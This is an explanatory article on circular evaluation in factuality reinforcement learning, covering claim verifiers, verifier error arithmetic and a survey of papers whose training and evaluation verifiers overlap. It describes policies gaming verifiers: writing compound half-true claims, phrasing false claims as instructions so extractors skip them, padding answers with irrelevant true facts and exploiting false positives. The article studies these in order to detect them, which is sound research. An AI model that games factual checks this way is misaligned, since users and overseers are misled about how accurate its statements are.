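# Circular evaluation in factuality reinforcement learning

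## What is a claim verifier, and how does it come to grade the model it trained?

Factuality reinforcement learning trains language models to make fewer false statements. An automatic checker scores a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. For longer texts, the usual checker is a claim verifier, a system that extracts the factual claims from a text and checks whether evidence supports each one. People could do this work, but it would be slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites about nine minutes of a professional's time to check one biography, and about $2,000 to check 505.

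Once a developer has a verifier running, it is also the obvious tool for measuring how well the training worked. But if the verifier makes mistakes, training on its verdicts can lead the model to give answers that score well because of those mistakes. If the developer then evaluates the model with the same verifier, the higher scores look like progress.

### From a biography to a score

Long-form factuality is the accuracy of answers that run to a paragraph or more, such as biographies or explanations of an illness. A single verdict of right or wrong suits them badly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted about 35 separate facts in the average biography that ChatGPT wrote at the time, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. So verifiers work claim by claim. Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist:

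> Ines Talvik was born in Tartu in 1931. She studied botany at Uppsala, described two new species of alpine moss and won the Lindqvist Medal in 1974. Her warmth touched everyone who met her.

A language model, the claim extractor, first splits the text into short statements and replaces pronouns with names, so that each statement makes sense alone. The verifier then looks for evidence on each claim, either with a search engine or in a fixed collection of documents. A judging model reads the claim next to the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. For the botanist the outcome might be:

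| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Talvik was born in Tartu | An encyclopaedia entry with the same birthplace | Supported |
| Talvik was born in 1931 | The same entry, with the same year | Supported |
| Talvik studied botany at Uppsala | A university page that confirms it | Supported |
| Talvik described two new species of alpine moss | Nothing on mosses | Unsupported |
| Talvik won the Lindqvist Medal in 1974 | A list of winners with the year 1984 | Unsupported |

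The last step is to divide the number of supported claims, F, by the total number of claims, T. The result is factual precision, here 3/5 or 60%. The long-form hallucination rate is one minus factual precision, here 40%. The extractor, search or document source, judging model, prompts, and scoring rule together make up the verifier stack.

"Hallucination rate" is a slightly misleading name, because the moss claim may well be true. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people label 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and left nearly all the rest unsettled. So an unsupported claim is usually one that a handful of search snippets neither confirmed nor contradicted.

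Three methods recur in this literature. FActScore breaks the whole text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt, adds steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims, and checks the rest with Google Search. VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built, extracts only claims that an outside source could confirm or refute, and also checks them with Google Search.

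These choices change the score even when the text stays the same. An extractor that takes everything would add "Talvik's warmth touched everyone" to the list, the verifier would find no support for it, and precision would fall to 3/6. Splitting also affects the score. Song and colleagues show that SAFE split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, each counted separately.

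FActScore also ignores how much an answer covers, so a biography containing one correct fact and nothing else gets a perfect score. VeriScore combines precision with recall, which it calculates as the number of supported claims divided by an expected number K, capped at 1. Song and colleagues set K at 26 for biographies. The Talvik text has a recall of 3/26, and the harmonic mean of its precision and recall is about 0.19.

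A verifier's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text it checks. Min and colleagues compared several automatic versions of FActScore with human annotation. One version differed from the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 points for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Training changes how a model writes, so a verifier's accuracy measured before training may not hold afterwards.

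### From a score to a training signal

The model being trained is called the policy, and the claim verifier whose scores guide its training is called the training verifier. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of this training loop, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

The policy receives a prompt, such as a request for a short biography of Talvik, and samples several answers. The verifier scores each one for factual precision. Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.6, so the best answer is 0.2 above it and the two weakest are 0.1 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and uses the results as weights in an update that makes the best answer more probable and the two weakest less probable. The process then repeats with the next prompt.

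Left to itself, this procedure favours anything that raises the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where the reference model is normally the policy's own starting point, the divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tian and colleagues give the reason: a policy that maximises reward without restraint tends to exploit quirks of the reward function. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it has no preference for truth. A shift towards the verifier's mistakes costs as much as an equally large shift towards accuracy.

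Nothing else in the loop makes that distinction either. If the answer that scored 0.8 ranked higher only because the judging model had accepted one false claim, the update would be the same. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from an idealised analysis of GRPO that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

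Real reward functions are more elaborate than F/T, partly because precision has loopholes that involve no verifier error at all. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as an online reward, meaning one that the system computes on fresh answers while training runs. In an early experiment they asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It named an immigration attorney and then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law. Their eventual reward has three terms:

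F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·W

The first term is precision, with a small correction to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 when a judging model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a training loop. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rebuilt it around another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, so that it finished in under five seconds, and kept the original for the final evaluation.

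### Verifier scores also choose training data

A verifier can shape a policy without serving as a live reward. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each person in their training set, scored them with FActScore, and compared all 45 pairs per person. When the scores in a pair differed, they marked the higher-scoring biography as preferred. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs, to make the preferred biographies more likely relative to the rejected ones. All the scoring was finished before DPO began. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore similarly to prepare their model for the online stage. From ten answers to each prompt, they kept the one with the highest precision and trained the model to imitate it.

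A verifier can also influence training more indirectly. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues used VeriScore to grade each step of a model's reasoning and turned the grades into reliability labels. GPT-5 rewrote the final answers to rely on the steps labelled reliable, and the model learned to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers. VeriScore was also the main measure of success. On a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average VeriScore result from 67.8% to 79.8%. Some increase was to be expected even if some labels were wrong, because the rewriting selected content using labels derived from VeriScore's own grades.

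Developers also save several versions of a policy during training. If they publish the version with the best verifier score, they are again using the verifier to select the model.

### Degrees of overlap

The evaluation verifier is the claim verifier that produces the reported results. Evaluation is circular when this verifier is the one used to train the policy, or is closely related to it. A verifier that selected the training data also counts as a training verifier. How closely the two verifiers are related depends on which parts of the stack the developer has replaced.

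| Evaluation verifier compared with training verifier | Errors that can pass from training into the results |
|---|---|
| Identical stack | All errors of extraction, search, judgement and scoring |
| Same method, another judging model | Errors of the method and the evidence, and any that the two judging models share |
| Different method, same search engine or documents | Mistakes and gaps in the evidence, and any errors of judgement in common |
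| Different method and different evidence | Errors that separate systems happen to have in common |
| People, or known reference answers | Human slips and faulty answer keys |

In the medal example, whether changing the judging model helps depends on which part of the verifier caused the error. If the first judging model failed to detect the difference between 1974 and 1984, another model might catch it. If the top search result had the wrong year, a new judging model with the same search engine would probably accept the claim again.

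Using different methods for training and evaluation can even change what counts as an error. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a verifier that looks only for contradictions between an answer and the retrieved documents, then evaluated by extracting claims and checking whether evidence supports each one. The moss claim, which the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, would pass the training check but fail the evaluation.

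*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) kept FActScore's method but replaced its commercial models with open ones. Scores fell sharply, from 71.6 to 46.5 for ChatGPT, but the ten language models in the comparison kept the order that FActScore's ChatGPT-based version had given them. This is reassuring about rankings in general, but less so about trained policies, because all ten models predate FActScore's release and so could not have adapted to it.

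*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for treating overlap as a matter of degree. It studied models that are trained on another model's answers and then judged by a model related to that teacher. It distinguished cases where the teacher and judge are the same model, where one is derived from the other, and where both belong to the same family. The bias tended to be stronger when the two were more closely related.

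The size of the bias also varied a good deal within the closest relation, where the judge had written the student's training answers. In one set of tests, two students competed, and each judge had written the training answers for one of them. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges, each gave its own student a win rate 24 to 28% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average for that student. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the difference was close to zero. So overlap makes bias possible but doesn't determine its size. Li and colleagues also found the effect strongest on subjective questions, so one can hope it is weaker for factual claims.

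Known reference answers leave even less room for error, even when the same judge is used for training and evaluation. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward and an evaluation that use the same GPT-4o judge and the same grading template. The template comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and the judge only has to compare an answer with the correct one. According to the paper, weaker judges may still pass answers that are wrong but very long, and a policy can learn to exploit this.

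Human checkers make mistakes too. When Min and colleagues gave the same biographies to two annotators, the annotators agreed on 88 to 96% of labels, depending on which model wrote the text. But a policy trained on a claim verifier has had no chance to adapt to the annotators' particular mistakes, provided that they judge the claims without starting from the verifier's verdicts.

### Why new test questions do not break the circle

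Researchers normally guard against overfitting by testing a model on questions that were not in its training data. Tian and colleagues did this with 59 people in their biography test set who were not in the training set. This split catches memorisation, because a policy that had only memorised Talvik's dates would do no better on another botanist.

A policy learns something like a style from a verifier's errors, and it carries that style over to new subjects. Suppose the verifier accepts a two-part claim when the evidence supports only one part. A policy that has drifted towards such claims will score higher for them in every biography it writes, including those of people who did not appear in its training prompts. Held-out prompts test whether the behaviour generalises to new questions, but not whether a different verifier would accept it.

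Verifier-specific gain is the part of an improvement that reflects one verifier's errors or preferences rather than greater factual accuracy. Checking for it requires a held-out verifier, which is an evaluation verifier that had no part in training, data selection or the choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the policy that the developer reports).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier. It checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria for each question, a task similar but not identical to claim verification. On the same set of test questions, which the policy had never trained on, the score from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the score from a panel of three stronger models rose much less and then levelled off. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases across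 their experiments, a criterion had several requirements and the verifier gave credit for an answer that met only some of them.

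## Why can the measured gain exceed the real one?

A claim verifier accepts some false claims and rejects some true ones, so the share it accepts differs from the share that is true. While its error rates stay constant, the measured gain is smaller than the real one. If training raises the rate at which the verifier accepts false claims, the measured gain can exceed the real one, and there can be a measured gain even when the policy has become no more accurate.

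### The verifier as a noisy test

Let p be a policy's true precision, the share of its extracted claims that are true. The verifier accepts true claims at a rate TPR (the true-positive rate) and false claims at a rate FPR (the false-positive rate, which *EAVer* (2026), a work on claim verification, reports as the "false support rate"). Measured precision, m, adds up the two kinds of accepted claim:

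m = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same equation for language models that mark answers right or wrong. It is easier to read rearranged:

m = FPR + p·(TPR − FPR)

The difference TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts false claims as often as true ones. If both rates stay constant, subtracting the score before training from the score after it cancels the first term and leaves the true gain multiplied by the index. Constant errors therefore make the measured gain smaller than the true one.

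Gupta and Joshi point out that the same index scales the training signal in GRPO, because comparing answers within a group also cancels a constant FPR. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this process and concludes that constant error rates mainly slow training, provided the index is positive.

A verifier can understate how accurate a policy is and still overstate how much it improved. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. At those rates, if VeriScore accepts 60% of the claims in a text, the evidence supports about 72%. That implies a true positive rate (TPR) of about 0.81 and a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.06, so most of VeriScore's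 errors are rejections of supported claims. A low FPR before training means that few unsupported claims inflate the starting score. But it also leaves plenty of room for the FPR to rise during training, which would add to the measured gain without any real improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy starts with a true precision of 0.45, and its verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20. Measured precision is then 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.515. The table compares three possible effects of training.

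| | True precision | TPR | FPR | Measured precision | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.515 | |
| Real gain, constant errors | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.585 | 7 points |
| Real gain and a higher FPR | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.6525 | 13.75 points |
| Higher FPR only | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.5975 | 8.25 points |

False-positive drift is a rise in the verifier's FPR on the policy's own output during training. When it accompanies a real gain of 10 points, the measured gain is 13.75 points. When the policy has not improved, the measured gain is still 8.25 points, more than the verifier would measure for the real 10-point gain without drift.

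With a constant TPR, the reported gain splits into two parts:

reported gain = (TPR − FPR before training) × true gain + (1 − true precision after training) × rise in FPR

In the mixed case this gives 7 points from better answers and 6.75 from drift.

Suppose a held-out verifier starts with the same error rates as the training verifier but does not drift. It measures a gain of 7 points, while the training verifier measures 13.75. Of the 6.75-point difference, 3.75 points are the training verifier's overstatement of the real gain, and 3 points are the held-out verifier's understatement. Two verifiers can also disagree when neither has drifted. If one has an index of 0.8 and the other 0.5, a real gain of 10 points appears as 8 points on the first and 5 on the second.

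Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies against one judge and tracked them with a stronger one. They don't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because the stronger judge also makes mistakes. They rely on the direction of the curves, since a fixed bias can move a curve up or down but can't make one fall while the other rises. The equation for m supports this, but it also shows that constant error rates stretch a curve as well as shifting it. Two scores can therefore move apart without any drift while both are rising, but they can't move in opposite directions as long as both indices are positive.

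The training verifier's own record is not enough to tell which case applies. A measured precision of 0.6525 is consistent with a true precision of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.35, a true precision of about 0.65 and the original FPR, or an unchanged true precision of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.45. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the same problem in an experiment where three different rules for correctness fit one record of verdicts. Correctness rises under two of the rules and eventually falls under the third.

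### The judge–truth gap and its limit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, works with the distance between the judge's score and the truth at a single moment. In the notation used here, this judge–truth gap is

m − p = (1 − p)·FPR − p·(1 − TPR)

The measured score rises when the training verifier accepts false claims and falls when it rejects true ones. In the example, the measured score exceeds the true score by 6.5 points before training and by 10.25 points after a real gain with drift. The verifier therefore overstates the gain by the difference, 3.75 points.

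Since the FPR cannot exceed 1 and the last term can only reduce the gap, the gap is at most 1 − p. This limit is 55 points for a policy with a true precision of 0.45 and 5 points for one with a true precision of 0.95. Zhou derived the bound for short answers marked by a judge without an answer key, and found gaps close to it where accuracy was low.

For long-form factuality, the room is often large. Amatya and colleagues measured a VeriScore precision of 35% for biographies written by an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 62% for its answers to general fact-seeking instructions. If those scores were exactly right, the ceilings would be 65 and 38 points. These ceilings don't show how much of the room training will fill, but they suggest that a small reported gain deserves more suspicion on obscure biographies than on questions the policy already answers almost perfectly.

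### Why does the error rate move?

The verifier's false positive rate (FPR) can change during training even if the verifier doesn't, because the rate is an average over the false claims the policy writes, and training can change which ones it writes.

Suppose the policy makes two kinds of false claim. The verifier accepts 10% of plain errors, such as a wrong year, and 60% of compound claims with one true half and one false half. If 80% of the false claims are plain errors, the FPR is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. If training shifts the mixture to half and half, the FPR rises to 0.35, even though the verifier's acceptance rate for each kind hasn't changed. These are the two FPR values in the worked example.

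A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors only if they have a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which do not depend on how an answer is written, from systematic ones, which do. The rate of random errors stays constant through training, but the rate of systematic errors can rise as the policy learns to trigger them. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, one verifier that wrongly accepted near misses ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, and the initial error rate did not predict how badly training would go.

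Even when there is a pattern, the policy must already produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, according to Gupta and Joshi. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers a counter-case from programming, where weak tests let some incorrect programs through. These false positives persisted but did not increase in any of the three settings compared, and in one they declined. However, the average hid the fact that nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. Drift should therefore be measured in each training run rather than assumed.

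Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published verifier error rates come from fixed collections of outputs, not from the outputs of a policy in training. They suspect that these rates understate how often such a policy produces false positives that it can exploit.

### What training can change in the text

The measured gain can exceed the real one when the judging model tends to pass certain errors, and partly supported claims are the obvious candidates. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims against their cited sources and agreed with a language-model evaluator on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, the evaluator accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. VeriScore, by contrast, tended to reject too much in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, so the direction of a verifier's errors has to be checked case by case.

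Some wording may raise scores without adding any content. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a way to look for such wording in summaries. The method finds word pairs that are unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, then appends phrases with no factual content to other summaries to see whether the score changes. Training a policy to raise the score amounts to a similar search, even if unintended.

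**Wording that the extractor skips.** *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim, which excludes opinions, hypotheticals, advice and instructions. The false claim that Ines Talvik, the invented botanist, won her medal in 1974 can be reworded as an instruction, "Imagine her pride on receiving the Lindqvist Medal in 1974", which tells the reader the same thing. If the extractor skips this sentence, the biography's score rises from 3/5 to 3/4.

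This route does not involve the FPR, because the claim never reaches the judging model. Suppose 45% of everything the policy states is true, and the extractor initially picks up 95% of true and false claims alike. If the policy's wording then causes the extractor to pick up only 75% of false claims, the share of extracted claims that are true rises from 45% to about 51%. With the TPR and FPR unchanged, the verifier's score rises by about 4 points.

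Claim extraction misses some claims even without pressure from training. Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore, a single, faster model that imitates VeriScore's whole procedure, and their human check found omitted claims in about 29% of instances. *EAVer* scores extraction separately from judgement, with a penalty for each reference claim the system misses.

**Loosely related evidence can appear to support a claim.** The human check of VeriFastScore also found verification errors in 8.5% of cases. About three quarters of these were false positives, often because the evidence matched only part of a claim or only its topic. Shared names cause a similar problem. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Each fact is true of one of them, so Wikipedia supports each fact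 separately and the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%.

Evidence can also change the TPR, because the verifier rejects true claims when the search finds no evidence for them. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article, the passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. So if a policy shifts from obscure facts to well-documented ones, the verifier will accept more of its true claims. In the worked example, a rise in TPR from 0.90 to 0.95 would add 2.25 points to the measured gain with no change in true precision.

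A policy can't learn a style from random scoring errors, but these errors can inflate a reported score if the same score was used to choose what to report. Suppose ten biographies each contain 20 claims, exactly nine of them true, and the scorer marks 90% of true claims and 20% of false claims as true, with independent errors. The average score will be 0.515, but the highest of the ten will be about 0.64, even though all ten biographies are equally accurate.

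If a developer trains on that biography and then scores fresh answers, the lucky part of the score disappears. It remains if the developer reports the winning score itself, for instance after generating ten answers per test question and keeping the best. Choosing among ten checkpoints has a much weaker effect, because each checkpoint's score averages over many answers. With 500 biographies per checkpoint, the same calculation gives an expected bonus of about half a point. Real selection also picks up systematic errors, which do not average out. In Zhou's experiments, choosing among a model's programs by a judge's score widened the gap between the judge's scores and the truth without any training.

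### Can the score be corrected?

If the error rates are known, one can solve the equation for p:

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives the correct values both before training, (0.515 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.45, and after training with drift, (0.6525 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.55.

The correction requires the new FPR, which is difficult to know. If a developer estimates both rates before training and reuses them afterwards, the corrected precision is (0.6525 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 0.65, and the apparent gain is almost 20 points. The uncorrected gain of 13.75 points was closer to the real gain of 10. In the case where only the FPR rose and precision did not improve, the outdated correction increases the false gain from 8.25 points to nearly 12. Dividing by the index reverses the shrinkage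 of real gains, but it also enlarges the false gain from drift by the same factor.

Lee and colleagues state that their correction stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect answers are the same in the test set as in the calibration set (the human-labelled sample used to estimate those rates). This may well hold for a new set of questions, but it probably won't hold for answers from a policy that has adapted to the judge over thousands of training steps.

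*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with shared error rates can fail badly even when the two models being compared are simply different models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

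So the correction needs a reasonably good verifier and human labels on the trained policy's own claims. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a true positive rate of 0.9, a false positive rate of 0.3 and a raw score of 0.3, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled examples. A developer who has those labels could also use them directly as a small human evaluation. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, none of seven corrected judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone.

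The correction can be small when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge with a true positive rate of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Gains that any precision verifier would confirm

Even a perfect verifier would have given a high score to the answer about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law. Suppose a biography has nine true claims out of 20, and the policy adds five that are true but irrelevant. True precision rises from 45% to 56% without any verifier error, although the reader learns nothing more about the subject.

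A model can also raise its precision by being vague, repeating itself, or cutting a biography down to one safe fact. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is human, which would earn perfect factual precision. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct.

These are defects of the metric, not errors of the verifier. Amatya and colleagues also observed padding with true but irrelevant claims after training. They estimated its effect by removing claims that a language model labelled irrelevant. For models that gave long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. Those figures are upper limits, because annotators confirmed only 55% of the removals. The untrained model lost about 7 points on biographies and 13 on general instructions, similar to the trained models.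 Padding therefore distorts a comparison only to the extent that training changes how much padding there is.

A held-out verifier does not help here, because it would confirm all 11 points in the padded biography. A careful human who checked each claim and calculated the same ratio would also confirm them.

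## How often do published results rely on an overlapping verifier?

False-positive drift is most harmful when the training verifier, or a closely related one, also produces the published score. In a sample of ten papers from 2023 to 2026, five scored their main results this way. A sixth used its training judge for one long-form benchmark and a different judge for two others. A seventh switched to another method of checking claims, and the other three measured their gains on short questions.

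### The sample

All ten papers train a language model to make fewer false statements, using automatic verdicts on correctness, and report scores on factuality benchmarks. Some use reinforcement learning, and others fine-tune on data that a verifier labelled or selected. The sample is hand-picked and leans towards methods that other researchers build on or use as baselines. It contains no commercial models, whose developers describe their tests in system cards. The count therefore describes only these ten papers. Estimating a rate for the whole field would need a systematic search or a random sample.

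Four of the ten have already come up: FactTune (Tian et al.), the VeriScore reward (Chen, Kulikov et al.), the Binary RAR contradiction check (Chen, Asai et al.), and the reliability labels (Luo et al.).

Three of the others also deal with long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, which rewards a policy for stating facts that the model could already produce before reinforcement learning. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a policy to list its claims and attach a confidence to each. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a long answer only if every claim in it has support.

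The last three papers test their policies mainly on short questions. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) and *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) check the facts in a model's reasoning during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a policy for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

| Paper | Training: extractor, judge and evidence | Evaluation: extractor, judge and evidence | Overlap | Human check, reference answers or other check |
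|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues (FactTune) | FActScore with Wikipedia | FActScore with Wikipedia | Same method | People rechecked claims |
| Luo and colleagues | VeriScore with web search | VeriScore with GPT-5 and web search | Same method | Known answers on two benchmarks |
| Liu and Wang | Policy lists its claims; VeriScore judges them against retrieved evidence | The same, but VeriScore also extracts the baselines' claims | Same method | Reference claims on one benchmark, for recall |
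| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore rebuilt around Llama-3.3-70B, with web search | Original VeriScore with web search | Same method, another judging model | Preferences of a judging model |
| Li and colleagues (KLCF) | Small extractor; Qwen2.5-72B judges against a Wikipedia index | Qwen2.5-72B extracts and judges; same index for FActScore | Same judging model | Preferences of GPT-4.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B extracts and judges against reference documents | GPT-OSS-120B on one long-form benchmark; Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on two | Mixed | Known answers on short questions |
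| Chen, Asai and colleagues (Binary RAR) | No extractor; a judge looks for contradictions with retrieved documents | Claim extraction, then a check for support | Different method | Known answers on short questions |
| Xie and colleagues (FARCA) | GPT-4o extracts; HHEM-2.1-Open judges against Wikipedia snippets | No extractor; GPT-4o judges short answers | Different method, one shared model | Benchmark answers |
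| Ren and colleagues (KnowRL) | GPT-4o-mini extracts facts and judges final answers; a small model checks the facts against Wikipedia | No extractor; GPT-4o-mini judges answers on three benchmarks | Same answer judge, no claim verifier in evaluation | Benchmark answers |
| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) | No extractor; answers count as correct, uncertain or incorrect | The same three labels | Same scoring rule | Known answers |

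The first five rows list the papers with close overlap. The count excludes FLAME and FactAlign, two other early methods that, according to Li and colleagues, also took their training signal from evaluators like FActScore.

### Overlap that enters through the training data

In KLCF, the large verifier's verdicts shape the factual part of the reward, although it never scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Smaller reward terms cover general quality, format and length. Before reinforcement learning begins, the untrained model writes eight answers to each of about 13,000 questions. A small extractor splits the answers into claims, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided, using ten passages from a Wikipedia index. This produced about 693,000 claims for the 14-billion-parameter policy.

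The supported claims become a checklist for each question, averaging about 11 items after filtering. A smaller reward model, trained on both the supported and refuted claims, estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The policy then earns reward for covering the checklist and for making claims that the reward model rates as true.

Suppose the untrained model writes that Ines Talvik won her medal in 1974, and Qwen2.5-72B overlooks that the list of winners gives 1984. The false claim can enter the checklist, and the policy then earns reward for repeating it. The same judge, using the same index, will probably accept the claim again at evaluation. If the judge regularly makes this kind of mistake, the reward model can learn it too, and the error will spread to other people's biographies.

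Li and colleagues call their final evaluation "externally grounded and model-agnostic". "Externally grounded" is fair, since the evaluation checks claims against retrieved documents, but "model-agnostic" is hard to accept because the same Qwen model labels the training data and judges the claims on all four benchmarks. The policies also belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

For the 14-billion-parameter policy trained directly from the base model, the gains were:

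| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with the same judge and index as in training | 46.8% | 61.2% |
| LongWiki, with the same judge and the benchmark's own documents | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Factory, with the same judge | 30.2% | 35.0% |
| LongFact, with the same judge | 68.5% | 70.4% |

The FActScore gain was also the largest for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter policies. Inflation would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the benchmarks contain different questions, and training on facts from Wikipedia may help most with biographies.

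KLCF does use a judge from outside the Qwen family, GPT-4.1, which compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on factuality and comprehensiveness. On LongFact, it preferred the trained policy about 95% of the time. But it preferred a version trained only on the checklist about as often, even though that version's precision had fallen slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. A version trained only on the reward model's ratings reached 79.3% precision but won just 37% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 seems to have favoured detail over precision, so its preferences can't confirm the gain in factuality.

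### Unequal comparisons with baselines

Liu and Wang first use VeriScore to correct the confidence values in their fine-tuning data, setting them high for supported claims and near zero for unsupported ones. A later stage trains the policy on pairs of answers that make the same claims, one with better confidence values than the other. The last stage rewards correctness: each claim judged correct adds 0.4 to the reward, and each one judged incorrect subtracts 0.6.

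Under this reward, a claim earns a positive reward on average if its chance of acceptance is above 60%, whether or not it is true. For example, a type of false claim that the verifier accepts 70% of the time would earn an average of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10.

At test time, the system drops claims with a confidence below 0.8, and VeriScore checks the rest. VeriScore extracts claims from the baselines' ordinary text, but skips that step for the new policy, which has already listed its claims. On biographies, the new policy reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Liu and Wang took the 47.1% figure from the earlier paper because they didn't have that policy's answers.

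The 19-point gap therefore reflects a change of training method, a change of extraction and a separate evaluation run. Most of it may still be real, but the comparison can't show how much. Liu and Wang also measure recall against lists of reference claims on a fourth benchmark, FactRBench, where the policy stayed competitive with its starting model. This is a useful check for missing facts but is little help in detecting false claims that VeriScore accepts.

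A comparison is also unbalanced when only one method has trained on the evaluation verifier, because the other has had no opportunity to learn the verifier's errors. Li and colleagues include both kinds of baseline. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, which scored 48.7% on FActScore, a policy trained directly on FActScore reached 57.6% and KLCF reached 55.7%. Intuitor, which learns from the model's own confidence and uses no verifier, reached 52.7%.

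This may show that training rewards closeness to the evaluator, or simply that checking facts helps. The order changed when training started from the base model, where KLCF reached 61.2% and direct training on FActScore reached 54.8%. Training on the evaluation method also doesn't guarantee a higher score. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a VeriScore reward as a baseline, its average VeriScore fell from 65.6 to 65.2.

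### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Researchers can use verifier scores to choose reward settings as well as checkpoints. Li and colleagues tried several weightings of their reward, and the trained policy scored from 48.8% to 69.6% on FActScore depending on the weighting. The weighting they call optimal, a compromise between precision and coverage, gave 61.2%. They compared the weightings using the same benchmarks and the same Qwen judge as in their main results.

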